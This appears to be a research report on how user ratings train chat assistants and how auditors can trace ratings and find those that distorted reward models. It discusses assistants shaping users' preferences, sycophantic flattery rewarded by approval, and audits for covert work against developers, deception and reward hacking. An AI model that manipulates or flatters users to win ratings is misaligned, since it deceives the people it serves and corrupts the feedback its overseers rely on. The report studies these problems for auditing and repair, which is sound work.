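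Initial reward scores a system by the preferences the user had at the start, so the system gains nothing from changing them, but it can still harm a user whose preferences change. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

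ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. It first keeps only the policies that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged from state of mind $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is inaction. From these it selects a policy that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. A language tutor might pass, if the student approves of the lessons both before and after learning the language. In Bob's case only inaction passes. An assistant that had to satisfy every person its user might become could do very little.

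A company cannot avoid the problem just by changing how long it measures. Over a short period, slow influence on users has less time to improve the measured results, but the company misses the lasting harm of clickbait. Measuring for longer reveals some of that harm but also gives the system more time to benefit from changing people. For chat assistants, replacing thumbs ratings with retention would lengthen the measurement period, which could help with one kind of influence while encouraging another.

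Carroll and colleagues use deliberately small examples and assume that the system's designers know every reward function. They prove that each objective can go wrong, but they don't show how often it would with real users.

### Whose preference should count?

In the worked example, the group that had used a neutral assistant approved of validating replies 72% of the time, compared with 78% for the other group. People without exposure may be uninformed as well as uninfluenced, so the lower figure is not necessarily what users really want, with the higher one a distortion of it. Going back to earlier ratings would also discard whatever users have learned, such as how to spot a bug.

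The case for honoring an earlier preference is strongest when the person set it deliberately. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. If the assistant has spent months reassuring her about her health, her new request is weak evidence that she has changed her mind for good reasons. But if she has recovered and her doctor has lifted the restriction, the assistant has no good reason to refuse.

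Always correcting preferences back to their starting point can also keep people from changing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a population in which each personal assistant estimates its user's values from past behaviour and pulls the user towards that estimate. When social conditions changed in the model, strong, inflexible alignment kept users attached to values that no longer suited their circumstances. This result depends on assumptions about how much assistants influence people.

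Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form preferences by acting, learning and using tools, rather than having fixed preferences for a system to discover. Schools and therapists openly try to influence people's preferences. Kanwal and Tran would judge influence by how it affects the development of a person's preferences, including whether the person endorses the change on reflection, whether the change rests on good information and whether it leaves the person more capable.

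Endorsement is hard to apply as a test because the company can ask users only after their preferences have changed. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice ends up happy with her unhealthy diet. Her approval would count for more if she knew what the assistant had done and could still say why she preferred the result.

A clean reference set can settle some cases. For instance, the saved replies could praise both business plans that lenders judged good and plans they judged bad. If exposure raised users' approval of praise only for the good plans, they may have learned to recognise sound advice. If it raised their approval of praise for the bad plans just as much, the company should not use those ratings as evidence of quality, even if users now sincerely like such praise.

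Lenders cannot settle questions of pure taste, such as how warm a greeting should be. On those questions, there is good reason to follow the user's later preference, since that user will read the next reply. A company could do so for that user without treating the preference as evidence of what new users would want.

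## What must be recorded so that a rating can be traced, and what do companies disclose?

Much of what an auditor needs to know about a rating cannot be recovered later, because engineers replace system prompts, experiments end and companies delete old chats. A company therefore has to save most of a provenance record when the assistant replies, before it knows whether the user will rate the reply.

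### A completed record

The entries below are invented. They describe a thumbs-up on a 300-word reply that praised a user's plan for a bakery.

| Field | Example entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Rating and time | Thumbs-up on 12 May, 40 seconds after the reply began to appear | Whether the user had time to read it |
| Chat model | Version C-14 | Which policy wrote the reply |
| Reward model used to train it | RM-9 | Whether earlier feedback already favoured such replies |
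| System prompt | Version 212 | Whether an instruction produced the praise |
| Memory | On, with two saved facts in use | Whether earlier conversations influenced the reply |
| Experiment arm | "Warmer tone", random assignment on 2 May | Which users form the comparison group |
| Interface | One reply, appearing gradually, with no request to rate | Whether the display or a reminder affected the click |
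| Earlier exposure | 143 sessions since January, 96 of them with C-13; 31% of replies validating | Whether use of the assistant may have shaped the rating |
| Source of the text and click | User typed the question; source of the pasted plan unknown; no sign of automation | Whether the reaction was the user's own |
| Permission | User allows training on chats | Whether the company may use the conversation |
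| Later uses | Dataset F-118, reward model RM-10, launch test L-31 | Where the rating had an effect |

To identify what a user was rating, a log needs the version of the system prompt as well as the name of the chat model. For example, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt a day before the April 2025 rollback, and a log without the prompt version would mix that day's ratings with earlier ones.

The older reward model matters because it influenced which replies users could rate. If RM-9 gave high scores to praise, C-14 will rarely write plain replies, and the new ratings will contain little evidence about them.

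The interface field should record whether the text appeared gradually, because this made a large difference to votes on compar:IA. It should also record whether the product asked for the rating, since people who answer a request may differ from those who volunteer an opinion.

The company has to record the exposure figures when the user submits the rating. If it calculates them during a later audit, they will include everything the user did after the rating. The share of validating replies depends on a classifier, so the company must also record the classifier's version. Even carefully calculated exposure figures will be too low for anyone who also uses another company's assistant.

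Authorship is often impossible to establish. A user may paste in a colleague's email, or have a second assistant rewrite the first one's draft, in which case the edit reflects another model's tendencies. The record therefore has to allow "unknown" as an entry separate from "no".

A company cannot detect a selection effect from records of rated replies alone. Suppose newcomers and frequent users see equal numbers of replies, but newcomers rate 1% of them and frequent users rate 4%. Frequent users then supply 80% of the ratings, and the company can tell that they are overrepresented only if it also records who saw replies without rating them. It can keep a random sample of the unrated replies instead of all of them. At one kilobyte per record, a billion replies a day would take up a terabyte, while a 1% sample would take up ten gigabytes.

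### From the click to the reward model

When C-14 writes the reply, the server gives it an identifier and stores the model version, system prompt, memory state, experiment arm and display settings under that identifier. When the user clicks a rating, the server adds the rating, the time and the user's current exposure figures.

That night, a program builds dataset F-118. It removes duplicates, clicks that look automated and conversations that the company has no permission to use, and it turns the bakery rating into a training example with the label $z = 1$. The program should log its version, its filtering rules and the identifiers of the ratings it removed. Without those identifiers, nobody could check whether a filter meant to catch abuse had mostly removed complaints.

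Engineers then train RM-10 on F-118 together with comparisons from paid annotators, and the training log includes the weight given to each source. RM-10 scores replies during the training of the next chat model, C-15. An auditor can establish that the individual rating helped to train RM-10 and that RM-10 helped to train C-15, but not how much the rating changed either model.

The thumbs-up also counted in launch test L-31, which compared the "warmer tone" arm with the usual version. If the company later withdraws the rating, it has to recalculate the test's results as well as retrain the reward model.

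Some training methods make ratings harder to trace. In DRIFT, for example, the chosen response in each training pair is text that no user wrote or rated. That pair needs links to the user's complaint and to the model that wrote the chosen response. A pair built from one user's thumbs-up and another's thumbs-down needs links to both records.

General standards could record most of these links. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes history in terms of entities, activities and agents. The bakery rating and F-118 would be entities, the nightly program would be an activity that used the rating and generated F-118, and the company's data team would be an agent. OpenLineage, an open standard for data pipelines, logs each run of a program with its input and output datasets. It mainly tracks whole datasets, so tracing a single click would also require every dataset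 to keep the rating identifiers.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposed a questionnaire to accompany a dataset, covering why its makers created it, how they collected and cleaned it, and whether the people in it consented. A datasheet for F-118 could give the share of ratings from users in their first week or the share that followed a request. None of these standards has a ready-made field for a rater's earlier exposure to the model, so companies would have to agree on how to define one.

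### The conflict with privacy

Exposure history is the most useful field for detecting shaping and the most intrusive. To record it, a company has to link a rating to months of the same person's conversations, which may cover illness, debt or a failing marriage. European data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for a given purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. It also gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. These duties still apply when a company replaces names with codes, as long as it can work out who the person is.

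Short retention periods can make some audits impossible. If a company deletes chats after 30 days, it cannot later work out what a user saw over a three-month trial. It could delete the text but keep a running count of each user's sessions and the validating replies they received. The counts reveal far less than the chats, but they are still personal data.

Deletion can also bias the results. In the earlier example of a three-month trial, 78% of people who had used a validating assistant approved of validating replies, against 72% of those who had used a neutral one. Suppose a fifth of the first group delete their accounts and that these people would have approved only 60% of the time. Approval among those who remain is then

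$$\frac{78 - 0.2 \times 60}{0.8} = 82.5\%.$$

If nobody leaves the neutral group, the apparent effect of exposure rises from 6 points to 10.5. The auditor cannot ask people who have left to rate anything, and should not keep their histories against their wishes. But with an anonymous count of how many people left each group, the auditor would at least know that the figure may be too high.

Tracing can help protect privacy. To honour a deletion request, a company has to know which datasets contain the person's ratings and which models it trained on them. The "later uses" field lists both.

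### What aggregate data can still establish

A randomised trial needs much less personal data than a study of ordinary logs. If the company randomly assigned users to the validating or the neutral assistant, each user's group label records which one they were given, so the auditor can compare the groups' average ratings without reading anyone's chats.

The company can add further protection through differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on one person. An analysis $M$ meets the standard at level $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data and any set of results $S$,

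$$P\big(M(D) \in S\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(M(D') \in S\big).$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. If each person adds at most one to a count, adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$ provides this protection. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$.

With 800 people in each group and $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise added to each group's approval count has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. This adds an error of about 0.25 percentage points to the difference between the groups, compared with about 2.2 points from ordinary sampling. The 6-point effect would be almost as easy to detect as without the noise.

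If the auditor divides the same total privacy budget equally among 20 breakdowns, each has $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and the noise produces an error of about 5 points in each comparison, enough to obscure the effect. Small groups are even harder to study. A group as rare as the 2% of gameable users in Williams and colleagues' simulations would include only 16 of 800 people. A larger trial would solve the numerical problem, but the auditor would still have to know which trait to look for before the company discarded the details.

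Aggregate data also can't show whether a particular person's taste changed. To find out, a company could recruit a panel of users who agree to let it link their ratings and usage for a year. Volunteers may be less concerned about privacy or more enthusiastic than other people, so an effect might be larger or smaller in the panel than among users generally. Randomly assigning exposure within the panel would still show whether it changed the volunteers' taste.

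### What the companies tell their users

The terms of the four largest consumer assistants differed in late 2025, and the companies revise such terms often. OpenAI trained on ChatGPT conversations by default and let users turn this off. But if someone who had opted out pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI said it might train on the entire conversation. Chats stayed in a user's account until the user deleted them. OpenAI then normally removed them within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons and for data it had already separated from the account.

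Anthropic asked Claude's consumer users to choose whether it could train on their chats. It kept the chats for up to five years if they agreed, and applied a 30-day retention period if they did not. When a user rated a reply, Anthropic stored the whole conversation for up to five years and said it might use it for training. It said it separated feedback from the user's ID before using it and did not combine it with the user's other conversations.

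By default, Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months and used them to improve its models. If users turned off this default, Google kept new chats for up to 72 hours and did not train on them unless the user submitted feedback. If human reviewers had seen a chat, Google kept it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deleted the original. Meta trained on conversations with Meta AI and gave people in the European Union a form to object, but offered Americans no equivalent. Its privacy policy set no fixed retention period for these conversations.

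These terms protect users but would also limit an audit. Anthropic's promise not to combine feedback with other conversations would probably rule out recording the share of validating replies (31% in the example record), because a company can calculate it only by examining the user's other chats. A session count or an experiment arm might be acceptable if Anthropic attached it before removing the ID. At OpenAI and Google, a person who had opted out of training could still contribute a rated conversation, but the company might have no right to use the rest of that person's history to interpret it.

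Under these terms, a user who clicks thumbs-down to report one bad answer may hand over a long conversation. People who know this may rate only their least sensitive chats, which would be another selection effect.

### What developers publish about filtering

Companies disclose little in their technical documents about what happens to preference data after collection. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys the public documentation of six model families from five companies, covering about three years of releases, using ten questions. One question was whether the developers filtered their human preference data, and the survey found the answers "very under-specified".

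| Model family | Published information on filtering preference data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | In 2022, removal of duplicate prompts, long prompts and personal information; nothing for later models |
| Anthropic's Claude | In 2022, removal of ties and the weakest preferences; nothing for later models |
| Meta's Llama | For Llama 3, removal of pairs with similar replies; for Llama 4, a general statement about using classifiers to select good data |
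| Google's Gemini and Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen | Nothing |

Even in the more detailed disclosures, it is unclear which data was checked. Meta said people reviewed annotations by hand for Llama 2, but this seems to have applied only to example answers, not to preferences. For Llama 3, it listed further steps, such as removing replies with too many emojis or apologies, but did not make clear whether they covered the data for its reward model.

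Disclosure has also shrunk. Chalkidis graded the documents on each question and found high-quality information only in early releases of GPT, Claude and Llama. Later reports focused on benchmark results and new abilities. The most recent OpenAI and Anthropic documents in the survey did not mention whether the companies still used human preference data, or how. Companies may be keeping their methods secret. Chalkidis also suggests that the methods may have changed too little to seem worth reporting, or that developers may now rely more on feedback written by AI.

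The survey examines companies' documents rather than their practices, so a blank answer does not mean that a company did no filtering. It also covers only the period up to September 2025, and none of its ten questions distinguishes product users' ratings from paid annotators' ratings. The most detailed public accounts of user feedback come from two other sources, Meta's research paper on heart reactions and OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update after it went wrong.

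The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template covers pretraining and later stages such as alignment. Providers must state whether they trained on users' interactions with the model, and whether they trained on data from users of their other products. A provider that did either must describe the products in general terms. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

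These questions would show whether a provider trains on user data, but a provider could answer them fully by writing "yes" and naming its chat app. The template does not require providers to disclose whether the data included ratings, how they filtered the ratings or how long the raters had been using the product.

Companies were already giving that level of detail voluntarily. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the scoring of developers by Stanford University's research centre CRFM, quotes OpenAI's description of the data behind o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025. That description includes "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", which covers a customer's chat or thumbs-up as well as a paid expert's answer. CRFM scored OpenAI 0 for disclosing how it acquired its data.

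### Outside assessors and auditors

Outsiders gained much more access to the companies in late 2026, but none of their announced assignments involves checking user feedback. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The stated aim was to let outsiders use information that Anthropic could not publish to assess the risks of building its models. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

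METR's first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It says that the team could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. An audit of feedback could meet the same obstacle, since the details of a reward model are also valuable to competitors.

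OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors for work on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors can receive "training and evaluation data", among other things, but only as each assignment requires, according to the company's terms as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Apollo Research's assignment comes closest to the subject. Over four months, a team of six will examine, among other claims, whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers' intentions. OpenAI has promised Apollo relevant training data and records of changes to training. A reward based on user approval is an incentive, but the flattery it produces need not be covert, so Apollo could complete this task without examining any user ratings.

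METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

The fourth assessor will examine OpenAI's tests instead of its training data. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study, starting in early December, of how well the company's internal evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The study could find a gap like the one before the GPT-4o launch, when no test tracked sycophancy, but it would not show which ratings had caused a problem.

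Six companies will soon add auditors under a government-backed agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised in September to maintain controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an independent party assess whether those controls work. The agreement's named risks include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. "Alignment" could cover sycophancy, but the reported commitments do not mention feedback data.

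Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary, and the audits themselves have no deadline.

Companies could include provenance records in those standards, though none has announced plans to. An assessor could also ask for them. Transluce can request more access during its pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals.

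## How are the ratings that distorted a reward model found?

Data attribution estimates how much a rating changed a reward model, which a provenance record cannot show. The direct method is to retrain the model without the rating and compare the two versions. Doing that for each of several million ratings would take too much computation, so researchers approximate the result using the model they already have.

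The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy, or how often it picks the reply that people preferred, but accuracy can look good even when the data is badly damaged. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped the chosen and rejected replies in increasingly large random shares of the hh-rlhf dataset. They had to corrupt 16% of the labels for one small reward model, and 33% for a larger one, before the average score gap between chosen and rejected replies halved, and accuracy did not fall at the same rate as the gap.

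### The influence score

An influence score estimates how much one training example changed a model's error on a chosen test set. For a reward model, the example is a pair of replies with a label for the one a person preferred, and the test set is a clean reference set. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $\ell_i$ for its loss on training pair $i$ and $L_{\text{ref}}$ for its loss on the reference set. The score is

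$$I(i) = -\nabla L_{\text{ref}}(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ lists how fast the loss on pair $i$ would rise as each weight increased. Training moves the weights the opposite way, so the gradient shows which way the pair pushed the model. The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $H$ shrinks the push in directions where the rest of the data tightly constrains the weights and enlarges it where the constraint is loose. The formula then compares the resulting change in the weights with the change that would reduce error on the reference set. A positive score means that counting the pair more heavily in training would raise that error, so the pair did harm.

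Take a reward model that scores a reply using only its accuracy and its agreement with the user, with both weights at zero. In the suspect pair, the user chose a reply that was one point less accurate and one point more agreeable than its rival, a difference of $(-1, 1)$. In the clean pair, an expert chose a reply that was one point more accurate and one point less agreeable, a difference of $(1, -1)$. With zero weights the model gives each reply a 50% chance, and the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss is minus one half times the difference:

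$$\nabla \ell_{\text{suspect}} = \left(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12\right), \qquad \nabla L_{\text{ref}} = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right).$$

If the Hessian is the identity matrix, so that the training data holds both weights equally firmly, the score is

$$I = -\left[\left(-\tfrac12\right)\left(\tfrac12\right) + \left(\tfrac12\right)\left(-\tfrac12\right)\right] = +0.5.$$

Training on the suspect pair lowers the weight on accuracy and raises the weight on agreement, and both changes make the model worse at predicting the expert's choice. If the rest of the data constrained the accuracy weight four times as strongly, the score would fall to about 0.31. A pair in which the user chose a reply that was both more accurate and more agreeable would score zero, so the method doesn't penalise agreement with a user who is right.

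The score measures the effect of a very small change in a pair's weight. In a dataset of 15,000 pairs, removing the suspect pair would lower the loss on the clean pair by only about 0.00003 ($0.5/15{,}000$). An auditor learns little from one score and uses the scores mainly to rank pairs for inspection.

### Planted flips and real mistakes

Min and colleagues tested the method on a reward model built from Llama 3 8B. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf and planted a bias toward longer replies in one experiment and toward sycophantic replies in another. In the length experiment, they labeled the longer reply as the winner throughout a fifth of the data, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. In the sycophancy experiment, they had two language models rate how sycophantic each reply was, then reversed 4.17% of the labels, in pairs where people had chosen the slightly less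 sycophantic reply. Their clean reference sets contained pairs in which the better reply was shorter or less sycophantic.

The gradient for one pair has 42 million entries and takes up 160 megabytes, which made storage an obstacle. The researchers shuffled the entries, gave each a random sign and added them up in about 65,000 groups, which reduced a gradient to 256 kilobytes. This approximately preserves the products between gradients that the score depends on. For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11 hours and the scoring afterwards took 92 seconds, so an auditor could try several reference sets in little extra time.

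| | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels reversed | 6.56% | 4.17% |
| Pairs in the clean reference set | 2,629 | 171 |
| AUROC of influence scores | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| AUROC of the best simpler score | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Extra flips caught compared with GPT-4o | 5.3 points | 14.8 points |
| Unaltered labels flagged when catching 80% of flips | 34% | 51% |

AUROC here measures how well a score ranks reversed pairs above unaltered ones. The simpler scores were based on measures such as the reward model's confidence in a label. To compare the influence method with GPT-4o, the researchers gave GPT-4o a few examples, asked it which reply was more helpful, and set the influence method to have the same false alarm rate as GPT-4o. GPT-4o is now old, and a current model might do much better just by reading the pairs.

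Influence scores work better than the alternatives, but they are far too imprecise for automatic deletion. To catch 80% of the sycophancy flips, an auditor would have to flag more than half the dataset, including about 500 reversed pairs and 7,300 unaltered ones.

The test on the original labels is more persuasive because nobody had planted the errors. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, judged the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores without seeing the labels. In the length experiment, they considered 47 of these pairs mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. In the sycophancy experiment, the figures were 55 and 33. More than a third of the flagged pairs had correct labels in both experiments.

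Min and colleagues also reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and retrained. In the length experiment, the largest such repair raised accuracy from 50% to 64% on test pairs where the shorter reply was better, and lowered it from 45% to 38% where the longer one was. Weighted by the number of pairs of each kind, accuracy after the repair was about 49%, no better than guessing. A model trained on the original labels did no better, so the repair mostly changed which kind of pair the model got right.

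The researchers also used the scores to find out what a poor rater was rewarding. They simulated a non-expert, Bob, who labelled 8,218 pairs with the wrong priorities, and an expert, Alice, who labelled 432. They trained a classifier to separate Bob's helpful labels from his harmful ones by the replies' correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then used the result to adjust his priorities, and his agreement with Alice, initially about 73%, rose by 15.8%. Real raters don't follow a formula, but an auditor could use the same analysis to find, for example, that the most harmful ratings favour long or flattering replies.

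### Comparing a rating with its neighbours

A cheaper method tests whether a rating fits with ratings of similar conversations. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, start from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each player with the average amount they add to every possible team. An exact calculation for a dataset would require a trained model for every subset of the ratings. The researchers, all at Google, replaced training with a change to the prompt. They showed a language model one similar rated example and measured whether the recorded choice became more or less likely:

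$$\Delta_{ij} = \log P(y_i \mid x_j, y_j, x_i) - \log P(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is a conversation with two possible replies, $y_i$ is the reply the person chose, and $(x_j, y_j)$ is the neighbouring example. If adding the example lowers the model's probability for the chosen reply from 40% to 10%, then $\Delta = \ln(0.10/0.40) \approx -1.39$, and the two ratings probably conflict. Song and colleagues averaged this shift over the 15 nearest neighbours and compared the result with the neighbours' own averages.

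"First-order" in the title means that the method adds one example at a time and ignores combinations. To check what this loses, the researchers estimated fuller Shapley values for 200 prompts from another dataset. The first-order and fuller rankings had an average correlation of 0.66, close to the 0.73 between two halves of the fuller estimate.

They scored all 160,800 training pairs in hh-rlhf, of which 160,490 were usable for training, in under ten hours of Nvidia processor time. They then flagged the 8,500 pairs with the most extreme scores, high or low. Very high scores can also signal mistakes, because they often belong to choices so implausible that almost any example makes them more likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each flagged pair with its most contradictory neighbour and confirmed a conflict in 41% of cases, which exposed 3,873 flawed records. It attributed the conflict to the flagged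 pair itself in 32% of cases, compared with 15% for randomly chosen pairs.

One error found in a similar audit of the dataset's test pairs involved a user who had been drinking and asked about driving home. The labeller had preferred a reply that suggested a test drive over one that offered to call a car.

Deleting every unusual pair could remove rare subjects. A question about an uncommon illness may have no close neighbours, in which case its score mostly reflects its unusual subject rather than the accuracy of its label. Song and colleagues exempted a pair from deletion if its prompt was among the 15 nearest neighbours of at most one other prompt. The rule protected 2,409 pairs, only 39 of which were confirmed errors.

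To repair the dataset, the researchers reversed 2,890 labels and deleted 974 pairs in which both replies were faulty or neither label could be trusted. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on it with direct preference optimisation. Accuracy rose from 68.45% to 68.96% on the original test pairs and by nearly 0.6 points on corrected versions of the test set. Another run on the repaired data, using an earlier build of the training software, reached only 68.55%. When the researchers continued training from a shared checkpoint with five random seeds for each dataset, the average gain was 0.15 points.

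The gain was clearer, at 3.6 points across the five seeds, on 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed. But Gemini had also chosen the corrections to the training data, so part of this gain may come from matching Gemini's judgement more closely.

A more basic limit is that looking for contradictions can miss the ratings that distorted a model most. Late in training, the model preferred the recorded choice in only 41% of the confirmed contradictions, compared with 71% of clean pairs. It had mostly learned the opposite of the faulty labels, presumably because other pairs outweighed them. A widely shared taste would cause more distortion and be harder to find this way. If most long-term users have come to prefer validation, their ratings agree with one another, and the method is more likely to flag ratings from the minority who still prefer frankness.

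### Where a clean reference set comes from

Influence scores can detect a preference held by most raters, provided the reference set does not reflect it. When Min and colleagues replaced their concise reference pairs with pairs in which the longer reply was better, the AUROC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the method was now ranking most of the reversed labels as helpful. An auditor who took reference judgements from frequent users could get similarly misleading results, because those judgements might contain the change the audit was meant to find.

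The reference set also has to resemble the training data. When the reference set was 145 concise pairs from HelpSteer2, whose prompts are more varied and whose replies come from a newer model, the AUROC was only 0.620. So lenders' judgements of business plans would be a poor reference for ratings of relationship advice.

A good set can be small, since performance levelled off at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. The difficulty is finding judgements worth trusting. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) used 100 random pairs from the held-out part of the dataset it was cleaning. A random sample works for finding careless labels, but it reproduces any bias that most of the labellers share.

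Experts can check answers to factual questions against evidence. For personal advice, a company could ask counsellors who do not use the assistant, but they may disagree with one another, and their professional standards may differ from what users reasonably want. The reference set then reflects a decision about what good advice is, and influence scores measure departures from that decision but cannot show that it was right.

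Language models do not settle which labels are wrong either. Song and colleagues had models from three companies judge 448 comparisons from the test set, and all three agreed on fewer than half. Gemini alone confirmed 191 label errors, but all three models confirmed only 38. If an auditor relied on one model to build a clean reference set, the set would largely reflect that model's judgments.

### When no single rating looks wrong

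Planted flips are easier to find than real drift. A planted flip reverses a choice that someone made, so the label often conflicts with the quality of the replies, whereas drift may make one choice only slightly more likely than before.

Suppose long-term users make 10,000 comparisons like those in the worked example, each between an accurate reply and an agreeable one. Without exposure to the assistant, they would have chosen each kind half the time. After months of use, they choose the agreeable reply 53% of the time. With the same clean pair as the reference, the 5,300 comparisons won by the agreeable reply each score +0.5, and the other 4,700 each score −0.5. Exposure added about 300 agreeable choices, but they have the same score as the other 5,000, so ranking by score can't separate them. Deleting all 5,300 would greatly overcorrect, because the accurate reply would win every remaining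 comparison.

The average score is more informative. It is +0.03 for these users and would be zero for an equally large group of newcomers who still split evenly. The difference is about four times its standard error, so an auditor could detect it with confidence but couldn't identify which ratings were shaped.

This fits Shapira and colleagues' theory that the raters' average bias is enough to tilt the reward towards agreement, even if no single rater is unusual.

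### Attribution to groups

A provenance record lets an auditor sort ratings by the user's earlier exposure, the interface, or the model version that wrote the reply. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* extends the study of rater bias from stable differences between people to changes in one person's state while rating, so an auditor might also compare ratings from the start and end of a long session.

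The quantity of interest is the change in reference error when a company retrains without a whole group $S$. The simplest estimate adds up the members' influence scores, but the sum assumes that each rating acts independently. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction. With $n$ training pairs and an average loss on the reference set, their estimate is

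$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta_{-S}) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} I(i) + \frac{1}{2n^2}\, u_S^{\top} H_{\text{ref}}\, u_S,$$

where $\theta_{-S}$ are the weights after retraining without the group, $u_S = H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell_i$ is the group's combined push on the model, and $H_{\text{ref}}$ is the curvature of the reference loss. The first term predicts that removing harmful ratings will lower the error. The second usually reduces that prediction when the members push in the same direction, because removing the hundredth near-duplicate achieves less than removing the first. In the two-feature example, if copies of the suspect pair made up 40% of the training data, the simple sum would predict a fall of 0.20 in the clean loss, and the corrected estimate would be 0.18.

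The correction can matter much more in real models. Heo and colleagues formed groups of very similar examples in six small prediction tasks, such as recognising digits, and retrained without each group. Adding the correction improved the rank correlation with the true effects by up to 0.67, and the simple sum had almost no correlation on the harder tasks. They also used the method to choose 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples for training Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing the examples with the best individual scores gave an average of 57.3 on seven tests, compared with 63.0 for a random choice and 66.9 when they allowed for interactions. None of these models was a reward model, but the results suggest that the highest-scoring ratings may not be the group that did the most damage.

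Opposite effects within a group can also cancel. Suppose long-term users have learned to judge code better but have also grown fonder of validation. A thousand code ratings at −0.3 and a thousand advice ratings at +0.3 add up to zero, so the cohort looks harmless. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, measure this hidden variation as half the variance of the members' scores, then sort the members into clusters that push the model in different directions. The simple sum tended to be less accurate for groups with more hidden variation. These experiments also used small image models, and the researchers checked their estimates against a mathematical stand-in for retraining. An auditor could catch the cancellation between code and advice ratings without clustering, by splitting each cohort by topic before adding the scores.

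*Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2026) instead proposes valuing each annotator's data as a whole. On image-labelling tasks, this led to more accurate models than averaging the scores of individual labels. It could suit a company that wants to compare interfaces or cohorts and doesn't need to judge each rating.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) give the nearest practical example for reward models in *Patterning in Practice*. They wanted to reduce a nine-billion-parameter reward model's preference for long and heavily formatted replies. Its training data was 74,508 pairs from Skywork, a public collection. They sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model, which avoided computing an inverse Hessian, and recorded how the loss on each training pair varied with the loss on a benchmark. This gives each pair a "susceptibility", a close relative of the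 influence score. They converted the susceptibilities into a new weight for every pair and retrained the model.

Accuracy rose from 42% to 57% on test pairs where the worse reply had the showier style, and fell from 88% to 74% where the better reply did. As a side effect, accuracy on the easy test pairs for safe requests that a model should answer dropped from 96% to 52%.

The researchers looked for training pairs that could explain the drop and found 2,112 in which people had preferred a full answer to a refusal less than half its length. The method had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, apparently in part because it treated them as examples of a preference for longer answers. When the researchers reset the weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13. Retraining gives much stronger evidence than a score because it tests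 the suspected cause directly.

They also compared the datasets that make up Skywork. Pairs from a dataset built to counteract style bias received above-average weights, as they should have. A company could compare model versions or interfaces in the same way if it recorded which ones each rating came from. No published study appears to have made such a comparison with user ratings, or to have grouped ratings by the rater's earlier exposure.

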